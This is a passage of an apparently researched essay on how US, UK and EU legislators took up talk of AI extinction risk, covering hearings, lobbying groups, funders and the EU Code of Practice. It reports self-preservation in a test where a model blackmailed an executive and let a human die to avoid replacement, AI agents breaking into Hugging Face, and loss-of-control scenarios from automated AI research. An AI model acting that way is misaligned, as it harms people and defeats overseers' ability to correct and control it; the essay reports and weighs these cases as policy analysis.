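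Amodei's order of priorities suited senators better than Russell's question did. A committee can write a rule about biological weapons using existing law as a guide, and members can explain it to their constituents. Blumenthal and Hawley announced an outline for a licensing law that September, but neither the hearings nor the outline produced a statute. Altman's advice had changed by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate to testify before the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. According to the blogger thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he said it would be "disastrous" for the industry if developers had to vet their systems before release. Cruz concluded that the catastrophe to avoid was losing the race to China, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

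### The closed forum on "doomsday scenarios"

Between the two Altman hearings, Senate leaders devoted a session to extinction risk. The Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, ran nine "AI Insight Forums" with three colleagues in late 2023, and the one on 6 December covered risk, alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend) and "doomsday scenarios". The forums were closed to the public, so there is no transcript of what senators asked or how they reacted, and the participants' statements are the only detailed record.

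The statements covered a wide range of opinion. Malo Bourgon led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had worried about superintelligence for two decades. He thought that building smarter-than-human AI with current methods would probably end in human extinction, and asked for domestic safety rules, an international coalition and controls on specialized chips. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, said his greatest fear was that exaggerated talk of extinction would help lobbyists win rules that crushed open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Hodan Omaar took a position between the two, proposing an institute to define AGI and test for it.

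Of these, Omaar's idea had the clearest influence, as the four senators' roadmap of May 2024 requested a better definition of AGI. The roadmap proposed neither Bourgon's controls nor the licensing agency that Altman had once wanted. The format may have contributed to this, because senators who heard a dozen or more experts disagree in private, with no vote to prepare for, had little reason to choose between them.

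### Two races with China, June 2025

The most detailed public discussion of superintelligence in Congress took place in a committee created to deal with competition with China. On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party met for an hour and forty minutes to hear why American AI "must lead". The transcript is *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

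Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who handled government affairs for the AI Policy Network, told members that the United States was in two races. The first was the familiar contest for commercial and military advantage, "played with new pieces", which he said America could win. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because scientists were warning that people might lose control of such systems whoever built them. For this race he recommended a classified program to test models for loss of control, and talks with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

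Beall's spoken remarks were consistently weaker than the written statement that the U.S. House of Representatives published. He presumably meant to read that statement aloud, because it spells out how to pronounce Krishnamoorthi.

| Written statement | What Beall said |
|---|---|
| "the existential challenge in front of us" | "the strategic challenge in front of us" |
| Nobel laureates "speak in unison of existential risk" | Laureates warn of "potential catastrophic issues" |
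| "it's not hyperbole" to speak of "an existential crisis" | "it might not be hyperbole" to speak of "a crisis" |
| The superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" | Left out |
| "We may need a treaty" | "we must consider a narrow dialogue with China" |

He was sympathetic to the warning but softened it by removing "existential" every time, perhaps because he was short of time or because his audience had come to discuss beating China. He still told members that people would be to a superintelligence roughly what snails are to people.

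Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, had been less cautious in his opening remarks. He played a clip from *The Matrix* that showed the last of humanity fighting machines that had "broken loose from human control". He then said China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI that would "surveil and suppress us". This danger is nearly the opposite of the one in the film, because it comes from China controlling the machines. He also said no AGI, American or Chinese, should be released until people knew it was safe, and that he was working on a bill to require this.

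Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that a system like "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be possible to build by late 2026 or early 2027. He described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude was told that a fictional firm would soon replace it and tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested. When Krishnamoorthi asked, Clark confirmed that in another test a model had let a human character die to save itself. He stressed that these were extreme, artificial situations.

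Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry that his computer could turn on him. Clark said no, because American companies did such research and published it, whereas nobody would know if Chinese models behaved this way. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. Clark's reassurance was incomplete, because publishing evidence of a problem does not fix it.

The other members' questions show how rivalry with China both brought superintelligence into the discussion and limited what anyone proposed to do about it. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, called for pursuing AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project and said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. His argument assumes the winner could control what it had built, which Beall doubted. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony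 had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow America down.

The witnesses disagreed on that question. Clark compared safety to airbags and seat belts, which helped carmakers sell more cars, and said he saw no trade-off so far. Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist, answered "Absolutely". He worried that Americans would become too preoccupied with what might happen, and suspected that nobody in China was having the same conversation. Clark's analogy works for products that customers can refuse to buy, but it is weaker for a danger that would affect everyone, including people who never bought the product. It also leaves out the race with a foreign government to get the technology first.

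Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that conducts its own research and development, and wanted to know what red line "we cannot allow the Chinese" to cross. Beall replied that the danger began when any AGI-level system could build its own successors, and he did not limit this to Chinese systems. Moran said he absolutely agreed, and that America had to win the race. One could hold both views, but if the red line also applies to American laboratories, winning the race means reaching that line first.

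Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, used the rivalry to argue for caution. She quoted Beall's testimony as calling superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, which put back the word he had dropped, and noted that companies still could not reliably manage systems that made things up and showed bias. She then asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI, whether the consequences would be global whatever the United States did at home, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that everyone would have to deal with. If all three answers are yes, outpacing China does not remove the danger. Her five minutes had run out, so she asked for written replies, but the space for them in the transcript is blank.

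The forecaster Peter Wildeford called the hearing the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Quoting him in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi welcomed the questions but thought members were still too fixed on beating China, which seems fair. China gave the committee its mandate and Republicans a reason to listen, and it let members talk about losing control without sounding like campaigners. It also shaped which remedies members supported. They wanted more electricity, tighter controls on chip exports and better government testing, all of which fit a race, and nobody proposed slowing American companies down. Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like the Geneva Conventions for AI at the extremes, but he too said America had to win first.

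### Spring 2026: a hearing, a roundtable and a livestream

Congress did not immediately follow the China committee's lead. On 3 March 2026, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help", at which industry witnesses said AI could fill labor shortages and save lives. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) described the hearing as a deliberate move away from doomsday scenarios.

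Six weeks later, on 16 April, members of a House Oversight subcommittee met for a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Anthropic had recently announced that only selected customers could use its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking, and several members brought this up. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether anyone thought that in this race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the think tank where Omaar works, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but added that the government should seriously fund research on AI safety.

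Much of the roundtable concerned other harms, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a report published by both the Office of Congressman Dave Min and Newsday. A Virginia Democrat worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and a South Carolina Republican worried about AI-made pornography that uses real people's likenesses. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, raised a form of loss of control when he said he feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would build guardrails in time and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire".

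The third event was a 75-minute panel that Bernie Sanders convened and livestreamed from the Capitol on the evening of 29 April. Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), a summary written by AI, carries the date 1 May and wrongly calls it a session of the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee. Sanders is the committee's ranking member, which may explain the mistake. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes the same speakers and the same exchange about odds. A formal hearing would have meant that the committee's Republican majority had chosen the subject.

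Sanders asked four scientists whether Geoffrey Hinton exaggerated in putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, and all four said no. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said the risk from unregulated development was "likely to be a lot higher than 20%". David Krueger, whose 2020 paper had found little research on extinction, thought companies could build superintelligence within five years, according to Responsible Statecraft. Zeng Yi, speaking from Beijing, said there was no scientific evidence of any way to make it safe.

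Sanders had chosen four people who already shared the concern, so their agreement is weak evidence about scientific opinion in general. He also overstated his case when he said the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat, since it had held a forum named after the threat.

The panel was new in including two Chinese speakers. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's expert committee on AI governance, called the idea of a race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the investor Marc Andreessen criticized Sanders for including the Chinese scientists. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). He later asked that scientists from the two countries draw up "AI redlines"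 (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). Beall had cautiously suggested a narrow dialogue ten months earlier, but Sanders was the first prominent member of Congress to try holding one.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

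Neither man had reported a new finding, and Hinton had long ago given odds at least as high. Axios explained that inside a laboratory a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but that ordinary people would never fly on an airplane with those odds. Lord Fairfax had told the House of Lords much the same in 2023, and few people noticed. The difference in 2026 was that real incidents had come first. In July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Russell had wanted regulators to treat behavior close to this as disqualifying.

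Dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked the Speaker for a special session on AI, and Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed "to wake up". Even Cruz, on a daytime television program, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", Reuters reported in *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch", and Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee. Moran, who had asked Beall about the red line, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

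The short legislative calendar did much to limit the response to the alarm. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use them for a bill on data centers. Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). One senior Democrat on a committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The same member supported a select committee, saying it would save staff from having to learn about AI.

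Congress heard a great deal of testimony about AI but passed very little legislation on it. Critics nonetheless exaggerated its neglect. Common Dreams quoted a journalist who was aghast at "almost zero hearings" on how AI threatened national security, privacy and employment, although Stanford HAI had counted 102 witnesses at AI hearings in 2025 alone and the China committee had discussed all three subjects in one morning.

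By mid-September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves saying that the pace should slow, but several Republicans distrusted them. Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist, said that any of these executives could stop work "in their own shops", so there had to be "something else going on". Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected big companies of using government to suppress smaller rivals. This is close to Kayser-Bril's argument, except that Knott feared the result would be too much regulation. Downing's point has some force, but it does not show that the warning is false. Each company may sincerely believe that stopping alone would only let another take the lead. Lord Hunt gave peers this reason for seeking an international moratorium.

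President Trump wrote that the idea that AI threatens humanity was "a HOAX". Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the House AI task force, said he took this as an attack on excessive regulation, and warned of a possible "Chernobyl moment" if Congress delayed. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) describes both men's positions and a bipartisan proposal for standards that would let organizations identify AI agents on their networks and cut them off. The proposal's Republican sponsor, Mike Lawler of New York, promised that it "isn't about stopping AI".

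Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (The Next Web, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). A week later, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to permanently ban AI superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Hawley chaired a formal Senate subcommittee hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on 30 September. He said Altman had declined his invitation to appear. Three years earlier, Hawley had asked whether AI would be a printing press or an atom bomb. He now wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems caused or, as he put it, "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). That rule would have helped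 Hugging Face. It would be useless after human extinction, but the prospect of ruinous claims for smaller disasters might make companies more careful before a larger one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, gave senators the fullest account of how people could lose control of AI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research, and guessed that this had about a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028. The group of agents that attacked Hugging Face had numbered about a thousand, and he said that companies that automated their research would run groups hundreds of times larger. People, he said, would be like a board of directors that relied on AI-written explanations to know what its company was doing.

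Beall had called this threshold the red line in 2025, when Moran asked what point the Chinese must not reach. In Kokotajlo's account, both companies racing toward it were American. Senators nevertheless disagreed, as House members had the year before, over whether slowing down would give China the lead.

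## Who brought the language in

Individual legislators such as Brad Sherman and Mady Delvaux raised superhuman AI before any organization was lobbying them about it, but few others followed. The language spread in 2023, when scientists and company heads signed the open letters and campaign groups and philanthropic funders were reaching legislators' offices. Independent warning, organized advocacy and industry strategy each explain some years and legislatures better than others. Industry strategy is the weakest explanation of where the language came from, but it explains how some companies behaved once legislators proposed rules.

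### ControlAI at Westminster

Much of the talk of superintelligence in the UK Parliament since 2025 has some connection to ControlAI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI adviser García Martínez reports 140 introductory meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 of them with parliamentarians in person. About 42% of the sample were MPs, 35% were peers and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to sign first. Once it had 40 or 50 supporters, members began introducing their colleagues.

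California Insider reported in December 2025 that more than 100 lawmakers had signed, including Lord Browne and Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister. By May 2026, according to lgonza and a co-author, 125 had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, so about 47 of the 650 MPs (7%) had signed. Roughly three staff did the work.

Their high ranking of ControlAI's campaign for speed, however, depends on which campaigns they compare it with. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the EU, signed up 87 MPs in a year, nearly twice as many as ControlAI and in less time. It had a wealthy Labour donor as its chair, a sympathetic press and an issue that voters already knew, so ControlAI's result is still impressive for an unfamiliar subject.

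ControlAI's campaign gained supporters more slowly after its first hundred, although García Martínez writes that the message is spreading "faster and faster". ControlAI's accounts date the start of the campaign to September, November or December 2024, so the first hundred supporters took 12 to 15 months. The next 25 took five months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the total at "more than 125" at the end of July. The briefings didn't speed up much either. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, had reached the first 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025, and the next 70 took another nine months. García Martínez's claim fits the run of Lords speeches in early 2026 better.

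ControlAI seems to have both organized people who were already worried and persuaded people who had never heard of the problem, though nobody has published the proportions. Andrea Miotti lists two Lords debates among the group's results, and Lord Hunt thanked it when he opened the debate on a moratorium. But three of the people involved, Browne, Camrose and Lord Fairfax, had already raised the danger to humanity in the Lords debate of July 2023, more than a year before ControlAI's first briefing.

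The supporters also want different things. Baroness Berger leads the campaign in the Lords, but she told Ahmed that success for her would include "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities", which a government could make while still building very powerful systems. García Martínez says conversations moved from regulation to prohibition as members learned more, though the statement they had signed asked only for regulation. ControlAI has since taken a full draft bill to the prime minister's office.

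Campaigners rely heavily on the words of the companies they want to restrain, as ControlAI's statement does in its first sentence. *Cheat sheet*, a guide for volunteers who meet legislators, lists figures to quote, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 10–25% chance of civilizational catastrophe. So company heads helped bring the language into Parliament, though ControlAI's staff delivered it.

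Legislators often hear who is worried but not much about why. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the reasons are weaker than the policy interest in them suggests. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the argument that advanced AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Someone who predicts a takeover has to show that many AI systems would want power so badly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems offered so far establish this. ControlAI could reply that legislators routinely act on expert judgment without following the proofs. Since July 2026 it could also cite the agents that broke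 into Hugging Face, though they did so to learn how a test worked, which is far short of taking over the world.

ControlAI has its own financial ties to the industry. Geo News' *AI regulations gain support from over 100 UK parliamentarians* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a backer. Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. A ban on superintelligence would hurt both companies, so backing ControlAI would be an odd industry strategy.

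The companies concentrated on ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. The science and technology department had nearly nine meetings with industry for every one with other groups. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37, more than all the non-industry groups combined. This might help explain why peers talked about extinction in 2026 and ministers did not, but the figures don't show what the companies said in those meetings.

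### The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI in Brussels

The Future of Life Institute had a different task in Brussels, because a law was already on its way and the question was what it would contain. After raising the gap on general-purpose AI in the 2021 consultation, the institute sent negotiators detailed amendments in July 2023. Brakel and Uuk wanted the law to require:

- an outside body, and not the developer, to assess general-purpose systems;
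- "know-your-customer" checks like those that banks make, so that developers would learn what businesses were doing with their models;
- duties that a company could not escape by declaring its system unsuitable for high-risk uses;
- a new EU office to coordinate enforcement.

The institute got part of what it wanted. The office exists and, according to Uuk, had more than 125 staff by July 2026, but the duties he lists in the final Act include neither customer checks nor compulsory outside assessment.

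Most of the paper's case rested on present or near-term harms. Brakel and Uuk cited language models' association of Muslims with violence, invented answers, cheap propaganda, and help for people who want to make chemical or biological weapons. They compared AI with commercial aviation, where the risk of death fell 83% between 1998 and 2008 under heavy regulation while traffic grew. They also proposed a recital about "systemic harms to society as a whole". Five months later the negotiators agreed on a category of models with "systemic risk". The proposal may have influenced that wording, but the EU's Digital Services Act had already used "systemic risks" for large online platforms in 2022.

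The Future of Life Institute also fought to keep binding duties for developers of foundation models when Germany, France and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead in November 2023. The institute suspected that the three governments wanted to protect two European firms, Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI. It argued that companies can leave a voluntary code, as X (formerly Twitter) had left the EU's code on disinformation.

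PauseAI, which came to the Parliament after the Act had passed, used blunter language. At its event in February 2026, Stuart Russell told members that the world was "on a trajectory towards a loss of control". PauseAI also reports him saying that most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence between 10% and 50%, and that eight in ten top researchers expect artificial general intelligence to cause a loss of control. PauseAI gives no source for either figure, and the survey result that Lord St John heard on a podcast in 2023 was milder.

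Members from several political groups responded warmly. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech conservative, called AI "a great servant but a terrible master". Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, saw momentum building for a moratorium. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Act, had signed the April 2023 letter that called parts of the pause letter alarmist, but he now said that loss of control was a real threat. He also warned about jobs, as did Uuk, who attended for the Future of Life Institute. The account is PauseAI's own and mentions no member who disagreed.

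### Scientists and company heads as witnesses

In the US Congress, the language came mostly from invited witnesses. Leach's study of the Senate's six "Oversight of AI" hearings examines their testimony most closely, covering 21 witnesses over 15 hours. Leach grouped short passages by theme to find which understandings of AI the industry's witnesses promoted and senators took up.

The witnesses most often told senators that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were defending American values against China. Extinction was not among these three main themes. Senators tended to drop the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman said that tools might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not, and at the next hearing Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also compared AI to a gold rush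 and said he did not think a pause would happen. Two of the witnesses at that hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter asking for a pause.

Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her own list is less lopsided. She labels 8 of the 21 witnesses (38%) simply as industry and another 3 as industry combined with something else, including Bengio, who runs an academic institute. Adding those 3 brings the share to 52%, and adding 2 who had left the industry brings it to 62%. None of these counts matches the "ten of sixteen" in her text. Three other witnesses represented news organizations and came to talk about journalism.

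The study has other limits. Leach did all the coding alone, with no check on whether a second reader would have sorted the passages the same way, and she does not report how often each theme occurred. The hearings all belong to one subcommittee, and two of them were about journalism and election deepfakes, where superintelligence was unlikely to come up. She was looking for industry influence, which may have made other messages easier to miss. For example, she lists Russell's estimate that AGI could be worth $14 quadrillion under benefits, though he called the sum "a huge magnet" pulling people forward, which sounds at least as much like a warning about incentives. She also says that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider limits on the companies, but Altman had proposed licenses and Blumenthal later published an outline for a licensing law.

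The findings count against the idea that companies used the hearings to frighten senators with extinction. They mainly expressed optimism about AI and stressed rivalry with China. Altman's earlier warning about superhuman AI entered the record only because Blumenthal read it aloud.

Scientists who raised the subject sometimes found it unwelcome. Max Tegmark was one of 23 experts at the Senate's second closed forum, in October 2023. He told the Washington Examiner, in *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, that he tried to bring up superintelligence but another speaker recommended leaving it alone. The article does not name the other speaker or give the reason. Tegmark also complained that lobbyists were using China to steer the debate, which is similar to what Leach found in the public hearings.

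### The funders and their fellows

Critics of this network usually start with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). Some of that money paid for people to work inside government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

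Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized the report, which found that the three senators working with Chuck Schumer on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies now.

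Open Philanthropy had published the names of its first 15 technology fellows, who worked on AI or biosecurity, and said they were going to agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert is therefore too strong, though few people watching a hearing would have known who paid the staff member sitting behind a senator.

A separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, drew the same complaint in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traced $2.9 million in seed money to Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million in 2023 to another Moskovitz foundation. Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic offices. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said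 the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves the fellows' work to their hosts. A person close to the institute said that some fellows were skeptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its apocalyptic arguments.

Stretton has a point about the funding but is probably wrong about whose interests it serves. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* notes that Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. But the *Examiner* connects the fellows with export controls on advanced chips, which cost Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, sales in China. One Horizon fellow worked on the subject for a House committee. Another was placed with Senator Jim Banks, who later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for the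 best chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it.

There is less evidence that fellows changed what members said about superintelligence. Neither Lazzaro nor the *Examiner* identifies a speech, question or clause that a fellow wrote. The roadmap that Schumer and his three colleagues published in May 2024, the obvious place to look for fellows' influence, asked for very little on AGI. Blumenthal's licensing outline came after OpenAI had asked for licensing and while a former OpenAI employee was working in his office, but that is not evidence of who wrote it.

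Other advocates worked openly. The Center for AI Safety registered its first federal lobbyist in 2023. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute launched that August, and its founder said its main concern was superintelligence. Matsakis found that it had met two dozen lawmakers by October. Its first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance. The sums involved were small compared with the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022, though that figure covered all their lobbying, including on taxes and antitrust.

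The Future of Life Institute is much better funded. Thorstad, relying on a 2024 news report, puts its funding for work on existential risk at more than $600 million. The money came from cryptocurrency, not from an AI company, but the institute can no longer present itself as a poor outsider arguing with wealthy opponents.

### Security officials and lawmakers who got there alone

Former defense officials gave the warning about superintelligence a respectability that campaigners could not. Browne had run Britain's nuclear forces as defence secretary, and Mark Beall had worked at the Pentagon before he testified to the House committee on China. Neither was neutral by then. Browne already supported ControlAI when he argued for a ban at RUSI, and Beall worked for an advocacy group. Ken McCallum of MI5 was a serving official not backed by a campaign, but he warned of loss of control, not extinction.

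Security experts and philanthropists also overlap. Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the Pentagon, also founded the Georgetown center where two of Horizon's senior staff had worked. According to the *Examiner*, he told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed export controls and a forthcoming White House order. If a senator got advice from a Horizon fellow, a Georgetown researcher and a RAND report, it came from people who knew each other and shared funders. They could well have reached their views independently, but the senator might have counted three unconnected opinions.

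Some members, such as Sherman and Lord Ravensdale, came to the issue without anyone introducing them to it, drawing on congressional testimony and on climate economics. When ControlAI started, Ted Lieu, the California Democrat, was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, according to lgonza and the co-author. García Martínez found that a member's background, such as a computer science degree or an interest in environmental problems, affected a meeting more than party did. The independent members are the best evidence that lobbyists did not invent the concern. Their record before 2023 also suggests that a concerned legislator without an organization can give a speech but achieve little else.

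### Who backed binding rules

A warning is easier to judge by what the person who gave it did when a bill arrived. The first serious American test was SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In Europe, companies had to decide in 2025 whether to sign the AI Act's code of practice, a voluntary document that helps them show they comply with the law. Uuk lists the companies that signed.

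| Who | On extinction or catastrophe | When rules came |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed the pause letter and the extinction statement | Supported SB 1047 |
| Future of Life Institute | Published the pause letter | Lobbied for binding duties on general-purpose AI |
| Elon Musk and his company xAI | Musk signed the pause letter | Musk supported SB 1047; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU code |
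| Anthropic | Its head gives a 10–25% chance of catastrophe | Gave SB 1047 guarded support after amendments; endorsed SB 53; signed the EU code |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman signed the extinction statement | Asked for licensing in 2023; opposed SB 1047 in 2024; signed the EU code |
| Meta | Its chief AI scientist in 2023 called the idea "preposterous" | Declined to sign the EU code |

Of these, OpenAI best fits the charge of industry strategy. Altman asked for a licensing agency when no bill existed, his company opposed SB 1047, which had real penalties, and by 2025 he opposed vetting systems before release. OpenAI argued against SB 1047 on the grounds that Washington, not California, should regulate the most powerful models. That position was respectable but also convenient, since Congress was not about to pass anything. OpenAI's record is close to Browne's account of executives who became evasive.

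Anthropic is harder to classify. It kept warning about AI's dangers and supporting at least some rules, but it asked for changes to SB 1047 before it would support it, and those changes weakened the bill. One could read this as responsible drafting or as a company shaping the law that would regulate it. Its conduct does not fit Kayser-Bril's description of executives who warn about the end of the world to keep rules voluntary.

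The signatures on the EU code are weaker evidence than they seem, because the binding duties apply whether or not a company signs. Meta, which did not sign, still has to comply and must show its compliance another way.

The companies that resisted rules most were not always the ones that talked about extinction. García Martínez quotes another campaigner's count of 299 federal lobbyists at four companies in 2024, of whom Amazon and Meta employed 191 and OpenAI 18. Many of those lobbyists work on other subjects, but if talk of extinction were the industry's main way of avoiding regulation, its heaviest lobbyists would probably use it more. Marc Andreessen, an investor who opposes most AI regulation, argues instead that slowing AI down "will cost lives". García Martínez also mentions two political funds with up to $200 million between them to spend on the 2026 elections against politicians who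 want more restrictions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen's firm both gave money to one of them.

### How the three legislatures differ

In Brussels, the most influential people were those who could supply wording. The Commission and the Parliament were already writing a law and asking for comments on it, so an organization with two policy staff and a good amendment could influence the text without persuading most members that extinction was likely. Warnings about existential risk reached members separately, through the pause letter and von der Leyen's speech.

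Westminster had no AI bill to amend, so ControlAI asked for signatures and speeches. The House of Lords suited this approach because peers do not face voters and can easily put questions to ministers. Peers accounted for 35% of García Martínez's briefings but about half of the Westminster supporters. But speeches do not bind the government, which is hearing mainly from companies.

In Washington, committee chairs choose the witnesses, outside funders can pay for staff, and competition with China gets attention from members who would never meet a campaigner. ControlAI was a minor presence there. By May 2026 it had briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices, with the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee. By September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in both the UK and the US. The American bill, a ban proposed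 by Sanders and Casar, had attracted people from well outside AI safety, including the environmental group Food & Water Watch, which petitioned for it in *Congress*.

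## Meeting rights-based concerns: displacement, alliance and conflict

Food & Water Watch lost nothing by petitioning for a ban on superintelligence, because its members can keep campaigning about water and electricity. A law has less room for competing concerns. If warnings about extinction push out concern for discrimination, privacy, work and democracy, this should be clearest when someone has to write a short list of dangers that companies must deal with. The EU produced such a list between November 2024 and July 2025, and discrimination was removed from it while loss of control stayed on throughout.

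### Four versions of the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act leaves much of the detail of its systemic-risk duties to the voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to write the code, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments commented on the drafts. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three groups on systemic risk. In 2016 Schaake had proposed deleting the warning about human survival from the robotics draft.

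The table compares the versions. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* gives the contents of the first version, and *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) quotes the third. Two of the three writers belonged to the working group, and Laura Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary adviser.

| Version | Main list of risks | Other risks to people's rights |
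|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Left open |
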